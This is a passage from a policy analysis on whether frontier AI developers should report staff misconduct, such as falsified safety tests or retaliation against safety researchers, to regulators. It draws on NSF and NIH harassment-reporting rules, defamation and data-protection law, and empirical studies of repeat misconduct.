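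The case supports both sides of the argument over AI developers. The SEC used existing securities law to punish a chief executive for hiding the reasons for his dismissal, so no new personnel rule was necessary. The decisive fact came from an employee, as supporters of whistleblower law would expect. But the SEC acted more than three years after the dismissal, and it did so because investors had received a misleading account of an executive's exit and pay. If a head of testing with an ordinary salary left an AI company over altered scores, the company would not have to announce the exit or explain any executive pay. Investors might still have a claim if the scores misled them about something important to the share price, but that claim would concern the model rather than the departure and might take years.

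### A disclosure rule about systems

Anthropic has proposed a law that would make developers disclose more about how they manage danger, without requiring them to report on their staff's conduct. The *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model they would publish a summary of their tests, the results and the safeguards adopted, and they would certify publicly that they were following the plan. They could withhold trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would endanger public safety or the model's security, if they identified and briefly justified each omission.

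The plan would have to name the corporate officer primarily responsible for carrying it out and describe how employees can raise concerns and what protects them from retaliation. The proposal would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations after the company had 30 days to fix them.

Naming the officer is easy and useful. If a company replaced that person, it would presumably have to revise the published plan, and anyone who compared the two versions would see the change. But the proposal sets no deadline for the revision and does not require the company to announce a temporary absence or explain a permanent one. A developer could suspend its responsible officer for two months, then restore or replace the officer, and publish nothing about the reason.

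The altered scores would be covered somewhat better, because they would appear in a published test summary and under a public certificate. If management repeated the claims after seeing the logs, that could count as a misleading statement, as it could under SB 53. The company might then avoid a penalty by publishing corrected scores within its 30 days. Readers would have the correct scores for that model, but still no reason to doubt other tests by the same person.

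## The case against reporting on individuals

A regulator needs names to connect one set of altered scores with other tests by the same person. But naming someone in a report identifies them to the government, sometimes before anyone knows whether they did anything wrong. Universities and scientists raised most of the objections to this in 2018, when NSF asked for comments on its draft reporting term, and NSF answered them in writing.

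### What NSF changed in 2018

NSF published the draft, *Reporting Requirements Regarding Findings of Sexual Harassment* (2018), on March 5. It received nearly 200 comments over the next 60 days, according to infoDOCKET's *National Science Foundation Announces New Measures to Protect Research Community From Harassment* (2018). Many came from individual scientists who simply supported the idea. Seven higher-education associations also supported the aim, but listed a dozen problems in a joint letter, the American Council on Education's *Comments to NSF on Sexual Harassment Reporting Requirements* (2018). NSF held a roundtable with professional societies in July and published the final term on September 21.

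| Point | March draft | September text | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Seven business days | Ten business days | Institutions |
| Meaning of a finding | No definition | Final only after any appeals | The accused |
| Measures before a finding | Leave, or any action that could affect the person's work on the award | Leave, or any administrative action | Complainants and colleagues |
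| Complainants' identities | No rule | The notice must not include them | Complainants |
| Method of sending | Email | Secure online form | Complainants and the accused |
| Plan for running the project during leave | Part of the notice | Dropped | Institutions |
| NSF's response | "Unilateral action" | Consultation first; suspension or termination only if milder steps won't do | Students and junior staff |
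| Partner institutions | Report through the lead institution | Report directly to NSF | Complainants and the accused |

NSF conceded many procedural points but rejected the change the associations put first in their letter, which was to stop requiring notices of interim measures. It instead widened the requirement by removing the condition that an action had to be capable of affecting the person's work on the award.

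### Leave before a finding

In the hypothetical case, the company puts its head of testing on paid leave in the first week as a precaution. Somebody else may have altered the scores, or a software fault may have caused the mismatch. But an official who reads a notice linking the head of testing by name to suspected falsification of safety tests is unlikely to forget it. The head of testing works in an industry with few employers and might never find out who saw the notice.

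One university told NSF that clearing people after an investigation would "not suffice to restore their reputations." Another commenter, who supported the rule in theory, worried that a wrongly accused researcher would suffer a second time from "a red mark on their name at NSF."

The associations suggested that an institution report leave only if it had already found the person responsible and an appeal was under way, or if the leave would affect work on the grant. They also wanted an appeals process at NSF. If NSF required reports of interim measures, they asked it to mark the file whenever a case ended without a finding. NSF declined to create an appeals process and answered the request about files only with a general promise to follow privacy law.

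NSF's main reply was that it would be unwise to wait until its older rules applied. Those rules required approval only when a project leader stepped away for more than three months or cut their time on the project by a quarter. NSF also pointed out that a notice doesn't bar anyone from future grants, because a bar requires a separate investigation by NSF's inspector general and a formal decision. If NSF replaced a researcher whom the university later cleared, the university could work with NSF to reinstate them.

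The point about time is stronger for an AI company, which may keep selling the model throughout the investigation. But the rest of the reply is weaker for such a company, because NSF relies on universities to treat the accused fairly. One university described several tiers of internal review under its union contracts, followed by a possible court challenge. Most private employees in the United States work "at will," so an employer can usually dismiss them without a hearing or an appeal. If a legislature copied NSF's definition of a finding into an AI law, a company with no appeals process could make a "final" finding within a day, so the law would also have to prescribe a minimum process.

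Another commenter proposed that universities report leave but that NSF act on a report only if a second complaint followed or the person moved to another university. An AI regulator could similarly use a notice of leave only to ask who now runs the tests and whether anyone has repeated the doubtful ones, without assuming the accusation is true.

Leaving the name out of a first report, as Wellcome allows, would protect the person less than it seems, because a company has only one head of testing and the job title would identify them. Requiring a second notice if the company clears the person would help more, but NSF's term doesn't do this. The fairness objection is a very good reason not to publish notices of leave, but a much weaker reason to forbid confidential ones, provided the company also tells the regulator how the case ended.

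### Privacy and the employer's legal risk

After OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in October 2026, its research leaders gave the usual employer's view. In a statement that Financial Express printed, they wrote that the company generally keeps "individual employment matters private" and that a public back-and-forth wouldn't resolve anything. This policy is often humane, because most people who lose a job over misconduct don't want the details known, and neither do the colleagues who gave evidence.

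The privacy argument fits this case badly. OpenAI publicly accused the three employees of a "significant breach of trust" and kept only the details private. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) noted that the company was no more specific about its reasons. A day earlier, one of the three, Mikita Balesni, had invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Once employees ask for the reasons, their privacy is a poor ground for withholding them. OpenAI may still have wanted to protect other staff, company secrets or its position in a lawsuit, but a confidential report to a regulator would put those at much less risk than a public one.

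Employers also fear that the person they report will sue. The research organization AURA warned NSF of lawsuits by researchers whose reputations suffered when an investigation became public, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science warned of defamation claims. Another commenter wrote that Arizona law forbids sharing personnel matters outside the institution. NSF replied that many state privacy laws allow disclosure to federal agencies, and told institutions to ask their own lawyers about particular state laws.

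A statute would protect the employer better than a grant condition does. Courts generally won't enforce a private promise of confidentiality when the law requires the employer to report. With or without a statute, truth is a defence to defamation, and qualified privilege usually protects an employer that makes an honest mistake in a report to a regulator, unless it acted with malice. Many American courts give more protection when the report is compulsory. In *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), New York's highest court held that a broker can't sue a firm for defamation over the notice that industry rules require it to file when the broker leaves.

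English law gives employers less protection. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that a company could owe damages for a careless reference about a man who had sold insurance for it, even though industry rules required the company to provide the reference. A legislature that wants candid reports should therefore state how much care employers must take and what protection they get in return.

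Data protection law raises a separate problem in Europe. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British version, an employer needs a lawful basis for passing on personal data. Without a duty to report, it would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" and weigh them against the employee's, and the employee could object. A duty would let it rely on "legal obligation" instead, which requires no such weighing and gives the employee no right to object. The employer must still keep the data accurate and send no more than necessary, and it may need further legal authority to pass on allegations of crime.

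But the obligation has to come from EU, member-state or British law. A California statute would not by itself give Google DeepMind this basis for reporting on a member of its London staff. Sending the data to an American agency would also have to satisfy the rules on international transfers. The British Parliament or the EU's legislators could remove most of the difficulty for their own regulators.

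### Complaints and investigations that never begin

A student who complains about a professor may lose the grant that pays her. The associations told NSF that this prospect, and the risk that a notice might become public under the Freedom of Information Act, could stop people from complaining. In response, NSF kept complainants' identities out of the notices and promised to look for a substitute leader before ending a grant. But in a lab with two students, a description of the case may still identify the complainant.

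Underreporting of sexual harassment was common before NSF required any notices. The National Postdoctoral Association told NSF that 28 percent of the respondents to its survey had experienced sexual harassment, and that more than 90 percent of those who had experienced it had not reported it. These figures don't show whether a reporting duty would discourage people from coming forward or encourage them by making consequences more likely.

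An engineer at an AI company who notices mismatched scores might own shares that would lose value if a regulator opened an inquiry, and so might the engineer's friends. Some engineers would be more willing to speak up if they knew the regulator would hear, but others might decide that the logs were probably wrong and say nothing.

Several people who welcomed NSF's reporting rule still feared that institutions would investigate less to avoid losing federal money. One organization's legal and management teams predicted that some institutions would hesitate to put an accused person on leave, and that complainants would be worse off as a result. NSF replied that it was "confident" that institutions committed to safety would keep using such measures.

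That was more a hope than an answer, and the law firm Pepper Hamilton (2018) soon gave universities contrary advice. It said they had treated leave as a step with few consequences for someone they later cleared, but now "should carefully weigh the costs and benefits" before using it. The advice shows that the duty had become a consideration in decisions about leave, but not that any university left a dangerous professor in a lab as a result. AAAS asked NSF to study the effects within a year or two. In response to a similar request, NSF agreed that periodic assessments were important but set no date.

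Part of the problem is what triggers a report. A union representing postdoctoral researchers at the University of California told NSF that accused researchers often stayed in their posts during an investigation, and sometimes even after a finding. It wanted institutions to notify NSF whenever they opened a formal investigation. Under that rule, an employer could no longer avoid reporting by not placing someone on leave, but it could still do so by calling its inquiry a review instead of an investigation. An AI law could start the duty earlier, when the engineer shows someone the logs and management has reason to doubt a safety test, regardless of what the company does next.

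Letting employees complain directly to the authorities also helps. NSF takes complaints from individuals, and in 2018 it was building an online form that might accept anonymous ones. A company has less to gain from ignoring a problem if it expects an employee to report it anyway. It also has less to fear from an AI regulator than a university has from NSF, because the regulator has no grant to cancel.

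### Reporting a critic

The employer writes the report, so it could also use the report against someone who had criticized it. If OpenAI had been required to notify a regulator about the three researchers, it could have repeated its published statement that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." The accusation would then be in a government file and look official, although no official had checked it. OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter, but a company that had retaliated could send the same notice.

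A notice could do the researchers considerable harm. A regulator that had read they were untrustworthy might discount their warnings, and a rival that heard of the notice might decide not to hire them. If the law protected compulsory reports as New York protects notices about brokers, the researchers couldn't sue for defamation even over a deliberate lie. Publishing such notices would harm colleagues too. The three wrote in their open letter that the "very public manner" in which OpenAI had discussed the dismissals could frighten other staff, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

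Yet a company can also retaliate by saying very little. Korbak says he never received OpenAI's reason in writing. Balesni predicted that OpenAI wouldn't send the specific concerns he had asked for because the dismissals were "pretextual," as KJZZ quoted him. A well-drafted duty would force the company to state which rule each person broke, when, and what they gave to whom. A critic can rebut a specific false claim far more easily than a vague one, and the company could expect a penalty if the regulator found that it had lied.

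For this to work, the person needs a copy of the report and the right to attach a reply. American securities law already gives both rights to directors who leave over a disagreement. The law could also make the employer declare whether the person had recently raised a safety concern. A regulator that received three such notices from one company in one afternoon would have reason to ask questions. NSF sent its notices to the same office that investigated retaliation complaints, so officials there could compare the two.

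All this depends on a regulator with the time and power to examine both accounts. Without one, the file would contain an accusation and a denial, roughly what the public has now, except that being on file would give the accusation some authority. A rule limited to the few people who approve safety decisions would keep most critics out of the file, probably including these three, but the regulator would then get no notice when a company dismissed them. This is the hardest of the four objections to answer by better drafting alone.

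### Protecting complainants and the accused

Complainants benefit most from a ban on identifying them, a direct route to the regulator and a prohibition on retaliation. The accused benefit from appeals before a finding becomes final, a right of reply, a correction when the employer clears them and a limit on how long the regulator keeps the file. Secure transmission and an exemption from public records law protect both. NSF could offer secure transmission but, as a federal agency, could not promise the exemption.

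Protecting the accused can conflict with protecting the person who reports them. The accused can't answer a charge without knowing what it is, and in a team of five testers the details may reveal who reported it. NSF avoids this conflict by leaving the accused's defence to the university. An AI law that gave the accused a right of reply would have to deal with the conflict directly.

The conflict is mild in the case of the altered scores, because the company can show the logs to the head of testing without revealing which engineer first compared them with the summary. But if the complaint is that an executive bullied a tester into softening a conclusion, the evidence may be one conversation between two people, and the executive will know at once who reported it.

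## Which events bear on AI safety, and whether past misconduct predicts later failures

An executive who bullies a tester into softening a conclusion makes a safety assessment less reliable, which matters to people outside the company. If the same executive harasses an assistant, the assistant may suffer more than the tester, but it is much less clear that the harassment increases the danger to the public. Anyone drafting a reporting duty has to decide whether the company must report both kinds of misconduct.

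A narrow trigger would cover only conduct that bears directly on a model's safety: falsifying test results, bypassing release rules, breaching security, or retaliating against staff who raise concerns. A broad trigger would cover any serious misconduct by a senior person, including harassment and expenses fraud.

The broad trigger is easier to apply because a company knows whether it has upheld a harassment complaint. Under the narrow trigger, the company must also decide whether the conduct affected safety, and it will be tempted to decide that it didn't. But the narrow trigger puts fewer people in a government file, and there is a better explanation for why each of them is there.

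NSF requires universities to report harassment even when it has nothing to do with the funded project. Its aim is to protect the students in the lab, and a professor who harasses one student is an obvious risk to the others. To justify an equally broad rule, a regulator responsible for preventing AI catastrophes would have to assume that someone who breaks the rules on harassment or expenses is also more likely to break the rules on safety. Researchers have tested similar claims in other industries.

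### An illustrative clause

The clause below is only an illustration and comes from no law or bill. The words in italics are optional extensions.

> 1. Persons covered: an executive of a large frontier developer who can approve or stop a model's training, internal use or release, *or a research lead who directs a model's testing, safeguards or security*.
> 2. Events: the developer finds that a covered person did any of the following, or told someone else to:
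>    - falsified or hid safety test results, or misled the board about safety tests or procedures;
>    - bypassed a rule on training, internal use or release;
>    - gave an unauthorized person a model's weights, or information that would materially help someone steal a model or defeat its safeguards;
>    - retaliated against someone for raising a safety concern.
>
>    *The developer must also report any leave or removal from duties that it imposes because it suspects one of these events.*
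> 3. Standard of proof: the developer has heard the person's answer and concluded that the event more likely than not happened. *For leave or removal, reasonable suspicion is enough.*
> 4. Exclusions: medical, family and other ordinary leave; a change of job with no suspected event; an honest mistake that the person promptly reported; contact with outsiders that the developer had authorized.

"More likely than not" is the usual standard in American civil cases. A legislature could require stronger proof, which would spare more innocent people, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could then stop its inquiry just before the evidence met that standard.

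The item on security needs careful wording because AI companies keep some secrets for safety and others for profit. Stolen weights could let a criminal run a model without its safeguards, while a leaked design might only help a competitor. The two kinds of secret can overlap, since a good design could also help a careless competitor build a dangerous model. But if the item covered every confidential document, companies could use safety reports to protect trade secrets.

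A company will rarely find its own chief executive guilty of retaliation, so the retaliation clause would work better if findings by courts and agencies also counted. Alternatively, the clause could require the company to report any dismissal of a safety employee who had raised a concern in the previous year, without having to call it retaliation.

### The clause applied to the cases

The head of testing in the invented case advises on releases but can't approve one, so a clause limited to executives wouldn't cover the case, even though falsified test results are the clearest safety event on the list. If the clause also covered research leads, the company would have to report if its law firm concluded that the head of testing had altered the scores, but it would report nothing if the head of testing resigned and the inquiry stopped. If the clause covered leave as well, the regulator would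 hear about the case in the first week.

As OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman would be a covered person under every version. The board's complaint in November 2023 that he had not been consistently candid is harder to classify. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the most prominent allegation in later reporting was that he had misled one director into thinking that another wanted Helen Toner off the board. If true, that would be dishonest but not deception about safety, so only the broad trigger would cover it.

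Toner's allegation that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes would fit the narrow trigger. But the old board acted without hearing Altman's response, so its decision would have failed the clause's standard of proof. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no confidential way to give information to WilmerHale's later investigation. A regulator that relies on companies' findings is exposed to flaws in how they investigate.

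The clause would probably not cover the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, because none of them seems to have directed testing, safeguards or security. But a company could plausibly argue either way about whether two of them were research leads. Mikita Balesni did "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems open to monitoring, according to the Associated Press, and Tomek Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation.

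Even if the clause covered the researchers, OpenAI's published finding wouldn't show whether the company had to report, because OpenAI hasn't said what information it accuses them of mishandling. A proposal about preserving models' written reasoning would hardly help anyone steal a model. According to Engadget, the researchers also wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite." If OpenAI had authorized those contacts, the exclusion would apply.

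The two triggers differ most in how they apply to another OpenAI dismissal, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, a brief summary of that report, the company fired a top safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false."

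The broad trigger would have required OpenAI to send the regulator an accusation that she denies and that has no obvious connection with model safety. Under the narrow trigger, the regulator would not have learned that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a product. The alternative version of the retaliation item would work better if her objection counted as a safety concern. OpenAI would then have to report that she had raised a safety concern and that it had dismissed her, and the regulator could ask whether the two were connected.

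Sometimes outsiders know only that a person has left. In January 2026 the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab parted ways with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, and OpenAI announced that it had hired him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026). No version of the clause covers a departure alone, and inferring misconduct from one would be unfair. The startup may also have too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer.

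The table applies the clause to publicly known facts. The last column assumes that the broad trigger covers both findings and leave involving executives and research leads.

| Case | Executives, findings only | Research leads added | Leave and removal also added | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented head of testing | No | Yes, if the company finds that they altered the scores | Yes, in the first week | Yes, in the first week |
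| Sam Altman, 2023 | Probably not | Probably not | Only if directors suspected deception about safety | Probably |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks, 2024 | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not, since neither seems to have been a research lead |
| OpenAI safety executive, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Barret Zoph, 2026 | No known event | No known event | No known event | No known event |
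| Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, 2026 | No | Only if they count as leads and the information bore on security | Same | Only if they count as leads |
| Job changes of Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, John Schulman and Johannes Heidecke; Greg Brockman's leave | No | No | No | No |

On the public facts, the version limited to executives and findings would probably not have required a report in any of the real cases. It could still be useful, because a company that found an executive had hidden test results would have every reason to keep that private. But it is unlikely to clear up the disputes that are already public.

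### Repeat misconduct among financial advisers

Some of the best evidence on whether misconduct predicts more misconduct comes from finance. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used the public register of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, to study about 1.2 million American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. The register has 23 categories of disclosure, many of which don't imply wrongdoing. The researchers counted six as misconduct: customer disputes that ended in a settlement; customer disputes that ended in an award or judgment; final regulatory, civil and criminal outcomes; and departures after allegations. They excluded complaints that were pending or that the adviser had defeated.

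In an average year, 0.6 percent of advisers received a new misconduct record, and about 7 percent had received at least one during their career. Among registered advisers with a record, 27 percent had two or more. If misconduct were randomly distributed among advisers, that share would be about 2 percent.

Egan and colleagues then compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so that differences between firms or places couldn't explain the result. An adviser with an earlier record was 2.4 percentage points more likely to receive a new one in a given year. The base rate is 0.6 percent, so that adviser's yearly risk is about 3 percent, or five times the average.

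The risk was 11 percent in the year after a first record, about 4 percent in the fifth year and still 1.5 percent in the ninth. Some of the early repeats may be several records of the same affair, but that can't easily explain a raised risk nine years later. Closer scrutiny might explain part of the raised risk, since customers and supervisors may be quicker to suspect somebody who already has a record.

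Even at five times the risk, about 97 of every 100 advisers with a misconduct record will have no new misconduct in the next year. By rough arithmetic, the 7 percent of advisers with records account for about a third of each year's new misconduct, so a regulator that watched only them would use its time well but miss most cases.

For AI, these results support the narrow trigger more than the broad one. They show that people who broke a profession's rules often did so again in the same profession. Egan and colleagues found that repeat offenders were 8 to 19 percentage points more likely to commit a particular type of offence if they had committed it before. The nearest AI equivalent is a head of testing who altered one set of scores and might alter another. The study gives much less reason to think that someone who harassed a colleague would falsify a test.

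It also shows that misconduct varies widely between employers. Almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record, compared with roughly one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. At firms where an owner or executive had a record, the rate of new misconduct was about 40 percent higher. This is only a correlation, and dishonest executives may choose dishonest firms, but it is a reason for a reporting rule to cover executives as well as the people who run the tests.

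Past trouble may predict later trouble less well in other professions than among financial advisers. Egan and colleagues note that about 1 percent of American doctors face a malpractice case each year, similar to the rate of adviser misconduct, but that more than half of all doctors face one eventually. They conclude that malpractice is "quite random." That may be too strong, because a few doctors could account for a large share of the cases. The comparison may still be relevant to AI, because malpractice cases often follow mistakes made under pressure, as do some failures in AI testing.

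### Private conduct and conduct at work

The case for the broad trigger depends on evidence that misconduct in one part of life predicts misconduct in another. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) looked for such a link in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*. They matched people in four professional groups to the names and billing addresses of paying users of Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people seeking affairs. Hackers had stolen the user data and made it public in 2015.

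| Group | Sample | Paying users among those with misconduct | Paying users in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 960 men with upheld or repeated complaints, and 960 similar officers | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers | 1,319 men with misconduct records, and 1,319 similar advisers | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Defendants in SEC fraud cases | 613 defendants, and 613 similar financial advisers | 4.1% | 2.3% |

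After allowing for age and experience, the odds of misconduct were 2.38 times as high for police officers who had paid to use the site as for those who hadn't. The figure for financial advisers was 2.23 after also controlling for their qualifications. The gap for SEC defendants was statistically weaker when the comparison group was financial advisers.

The fourth group was 2,654 chief executives and 2,797 finance chiefs of listed companies. Of these, 47 chief executives and 48 finance chiefs had paid to use the site. In an average year, 5.6 percent of the companies faced a shareholder class action or had to correct their accounts. The risk was 5.6 percentage points higher, or roughly double, at companies whose chief executive or finance chief was a paying user.

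Private and professional conduct do seem to be linked, but the link would be a poor basis for suspecting any particular person. About 97 percent of the police officers with misconduct had no paid account. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that the site captures only some infidelity. They also can't fully rule out that companies inclined to misconduct choose executives with such accounts.

They also found no link between corporate misconduct and use of the site by executives below the top two posts. That result is relevant to AI because a head of testing usually ranks below those posts. It isn't decisive, though, because a head of testing has much more direct control over test results than most executives have over their company's accounts.

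Legal records show a similar pattern. *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2012) compared 109 companies that the SEC had pursued for accounting fraud with 109 similar companies that it hadn't. Licensed investigators searched public databases for the executives' legal records, which ranged from speeding tickets to drug offences and domestic violence.

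Before the frauds began, 20 percent of the chief executives at the fraud companies had a record, compared with 4.5 percent at the others (about 22 people and five people). In this sample, the risk of fraud in the following year was about 120 percent higher at a company whose chief executive had a record. The researchers also compared chief executives with finance chiefs inside 75 of the fraud companies, to rule out differences between companies as an explanation. The SEC was 42 percent more likely to name an executive as a perpetrator if that person had a record.

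Davidson and colleagues warn that their samples are small, that half of the companies in the main sample had committed fraud, a far higher share than is typical, and that they could study only frauds the SEC had caught. The 120 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much more likely fraud is at an ordinary company.

Their negative results may be more useful for AI. The chief executive's legal record didn't predict either fraud by other insiders or honest accounting errors. At companies with such errors, 8 percent of chief executives had a record, compared with 7 percent at other companies. But the risk of a serious error was about 41 percent lower under frugal chief executives, defined as those who owned no expensive house, no boat longer than 25 feet and no car that had cost more than $75,000. Davidson and colleagues suggest that frugal executives keep tighter control of their companies.

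Many AI safety failures probably resemble accounting errors more than fraud. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's executives reportedly responded to staff warnings about poor monitoring by saying that tests had to move fast. If so, the problem was haste, and a record of past misconduct might not have predicted it.

In newer work from the same line of research, *Executives' Legal Records and the Deterrent Effect of Corporate Governance*, Davidson (2020) found that executives with legal records profited more from trading their own company's shares than their colleagues did. Bans on trading at sensitive times reduced the profits of executives who had only traffic offences, but seemed to have no effect on those with serious offences. If safety rules worked the same way, a company couldn't rely on its internal rules to restrain the people most likely to break them. But they may well not, because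 insider trading makes the trader money directly, while falsifying a safety test usually doesn't.

In an overview of this research, Dey (2022) advises company boards to pay attention to executives' behaviour off the job. That is a more modest step than reporting such behaviour to a government. A board can weigh a weak signal alongside everything else it knows about an executive, whereas a regulator may know little beyond what is in the notice.

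Psychologists have long disputed whether honesty carries over from one setting to another. Griffin and colleagues describe situationism, the view that conduct depends largely on context. Their results count against a strong version of that view, but the effects are modest, so circumstances such as a tight release date could still strongly influence conduct.

### What the studies can't show about AI safety

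None of these researchers studied AI companies or safety tests. The broad trigger would collect workplace harassment findings, but none of the researchers tested whether such findings predict later dishonesty about safety. Griffin and colleagues suggest that reducing sexual misconduct at work might also reduce fraud, but they offer this only as a possible implication.

The evidence therefore gives reasonable support for reporting a falsified test and rechecking the same person's other tests, but only weak support for reporting every serious offence. A legislature might still want AI companies to report harassment to protect their staff, as NSF protects students, but it should then justify the requirement on that ground and have the reports sent to an agency that deals with employment.

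Better data would be hard to get. If reporting rules covered 200 people across the industry, and they committed misconduct at the same rate as financial advisers, there would be about one new case a year. Researchers would need decades to collect a convincing sample. They would learn faster from lesser failures, such as unexplained differences between logs and summaries, late corrections and breaches of internal safety rules.

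Outside assessors could collect some of this evidence by rerunning a random sample of each company's safety tests without knowing who had signed the originals. A researcher with confidential access to personnel files could then compare the error rates of people with earlier misconduct findings and similar colleagues without any. The files would need to separate harassment from dishonesty and include people the company had cleared. If the tests signed by people with harassment findings were no less accurate than the rest, the case for the broad trigger would be much weaker.

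## Whether compulsory reports bring hidden cases to light

A company that conceals a falsified safety test can also fail to report the person who falsified it. No AI law has yet tested whether a duty to report would make developers disclose cases they would rather keep private. Universities, hospitals and brokerage firms have had such duties for years, and their records suggest mixed results. Employers probably send more reports when they have to, but they keep considerable control over which cases become reportable and what the reports reveal.

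### The rise in reports to NIH

HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Generally Implemented the Safe Workplace Federal Reporting* (2025), an audit by NIH's parent department, begins with 848 complaints and notices about harassment and similar conduct that NIH received between January 1, 2018, and May 9, 2024. The auditors excluded 18 that named no researcher. Individuals had sent 699 of the remaining 830, and institutions had sent 131.

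Employers therefore supplied about one case in six, and NIH heard about the rest from people who had no duty to report them. The comparison is a little unfair to employers, because an individual can report an unproven allegation, while an institution's duty to report begins only after it has removed or disciplined someone.

Reports from institutions rose after Congress made them compulsory in July 2022. The table's figures for individuals are the yearly totals minus the institutions' reports.

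| Cases reported to NIH | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By institutions | 24 | 30 | 42 |
| By individuals | 138 | 156 | 150 |
| Total | 162 | 186 | 192 |
| Institutions' share | 15% | 16% | 22% |

Institutions sent 60 reports in the four and a half years before the duty began, or about one a month, and 71 in the 22 months after it, or about three a month. NIH officials told the auditors that the duty was one reason for the increase.

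The new duty to report wasn't the only change. NIH created a web form in 2019 for reports of sexual harassment only, widened it in 2021 to cover other conduct that could create a hostile workplace, and later adapted it so that institutions could file reports through it. NIH also publicized the duty. Some universities may have reported more simply because they now knew where to send a report.

The auditors had no comparison group because the duty covered all similar institutions. Nobody knows how many researchers universities discipline each year, so the 42 reports in 2023 could be nearly all the qualifying cases or a small fraction of them. The auditors wrote that they "could not establish" whether institutions had reported every case they should have.

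Reports from individuals can serve as a rough comparison group because the duty didn't apply to individuals. Between 2022 and 2023, individuals' reports fell slightly, while institutions' reports rose by 40 percent. If growing public concern about harassment had caused the whole increase, both numbers should have risen. This is some evidence that the duty mattered, but its effect can't be separated from that of NIH's efforts to publicize it, and chance alone could produce a difference of 12 reports.

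### What the auditors found in 37 files

The auditors read 37 of the 830 files closely. Individuals had sent 20 of them, and institutions had sent 15 under the new duty and two before it. The auditors chose files with features such as a researcher who had left or who faced several allegations, so the proportions below may not hold for the other cases.

Four of the 15 compulsory reports reached NIH late, 32 to 50 days after the institution had acted, when the limit was 30. The delays were short, but NIH did nothing about them and had no procedure for responding. It has since promised to record whether each report is on time, send warning letters about late ones, and write to the head of the university if the response is inadequate. HHS OIG listed all three of its recommendations as unimplemented on its website, with an update expected in June 2026.

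The reports led NIH to act. Institutions had upheld the allegations in 24 of the 37 cases, and NIH took steps concerning the researcher in all 24, such as removing them from grant review panels. It also placed alerts in its grants system requiring staff to get clearance before issuing or changing an award, but the auditors found that it had failed to add an alert in two upheld cases.

NIH changed the grant itself in 12 of the 15 compulsory cases, usually by replacing the researcher, ending the grant or letting it move. It did so in two of the eight upheld cases that individuals had reported. This is probably because a university that reports discipline has often already taken the researcher off the project and needs NIH to approve a replacement, which makes the report easier to act on.

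Those eight cases also show the limits of relying on employers. In each, an individual reported misconduct to NIH and the institution confirmed it. The audit doesn't establish whether the institutions would have reported these cases themselves, or whether the reporting duty covered all of them, so they aren't a count of concealed cases. Complaints bring in both real misconduct and mistaken accusations. Institutions rejected 11 of the other individual complaints and were still investigating one.

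In one of the 37 cases, HHS OIG found that an institution "was not fully transparent" about a harassment case against one of its researchers. The researcher moved to another institution, and NIH allowed several grants to follow. NIH learned how serious the case was only afterwards, and then had to negotiate with both institutions over what protections were in place. NIH's 2026 power to delay a transfer while concerns are unresolved would help in such a case only if NIH knew there were concerns.

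NIH has no legal authority to investigate harassment at institutions, so it depends on what they disclose. It also doesn't interview the accused researcher, because it considers its relationship to be with the institution. In two of the sampled cases, researchers complained to NIH that they had been harassed. Their institutions rejected the complaints and found that the researchers had themselves broken various policies. NIH accepted those findings and opened cases against both researchers.

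The institutions may have been right both times. But if either had invented a charge to silence a complainant, NIH would have had little chance of noticing. An AI regulator with no more power than NIH would likewise have to take a company's word about a dismissed safety researcher.

NIH was also slow with some of the cases. In two, it went more than a year without asking how the institution's investigation was going, and it blamed staffing levels for some of its delays. An AI developer could report on time to an understaffed office and still release another model before anyone there read the report.

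### NSF's count and a random sample

NSF estimated the burden of the new term in its 2018 *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Submission*. It called the number of notices to expect "largely unknown" and assumed up to 100 a year. It received 16 in roughly the first year, 13 of them in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2019, according to *NSF Receives Reports of 16 Cases of Alleged Harassment by Grantees* (Mervis, 2019). NSF does not appear to have published a later total.

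NSF officials were surprised that the number was so high, because the term then applied only to grants made or amended since October 2018. The estimate of 100 was for budgeting paperwork. NIH (2022) assumed that 240 institutions a year would use its form for the same purpose, so neither shortfall is evidence that universities were hiding cases.

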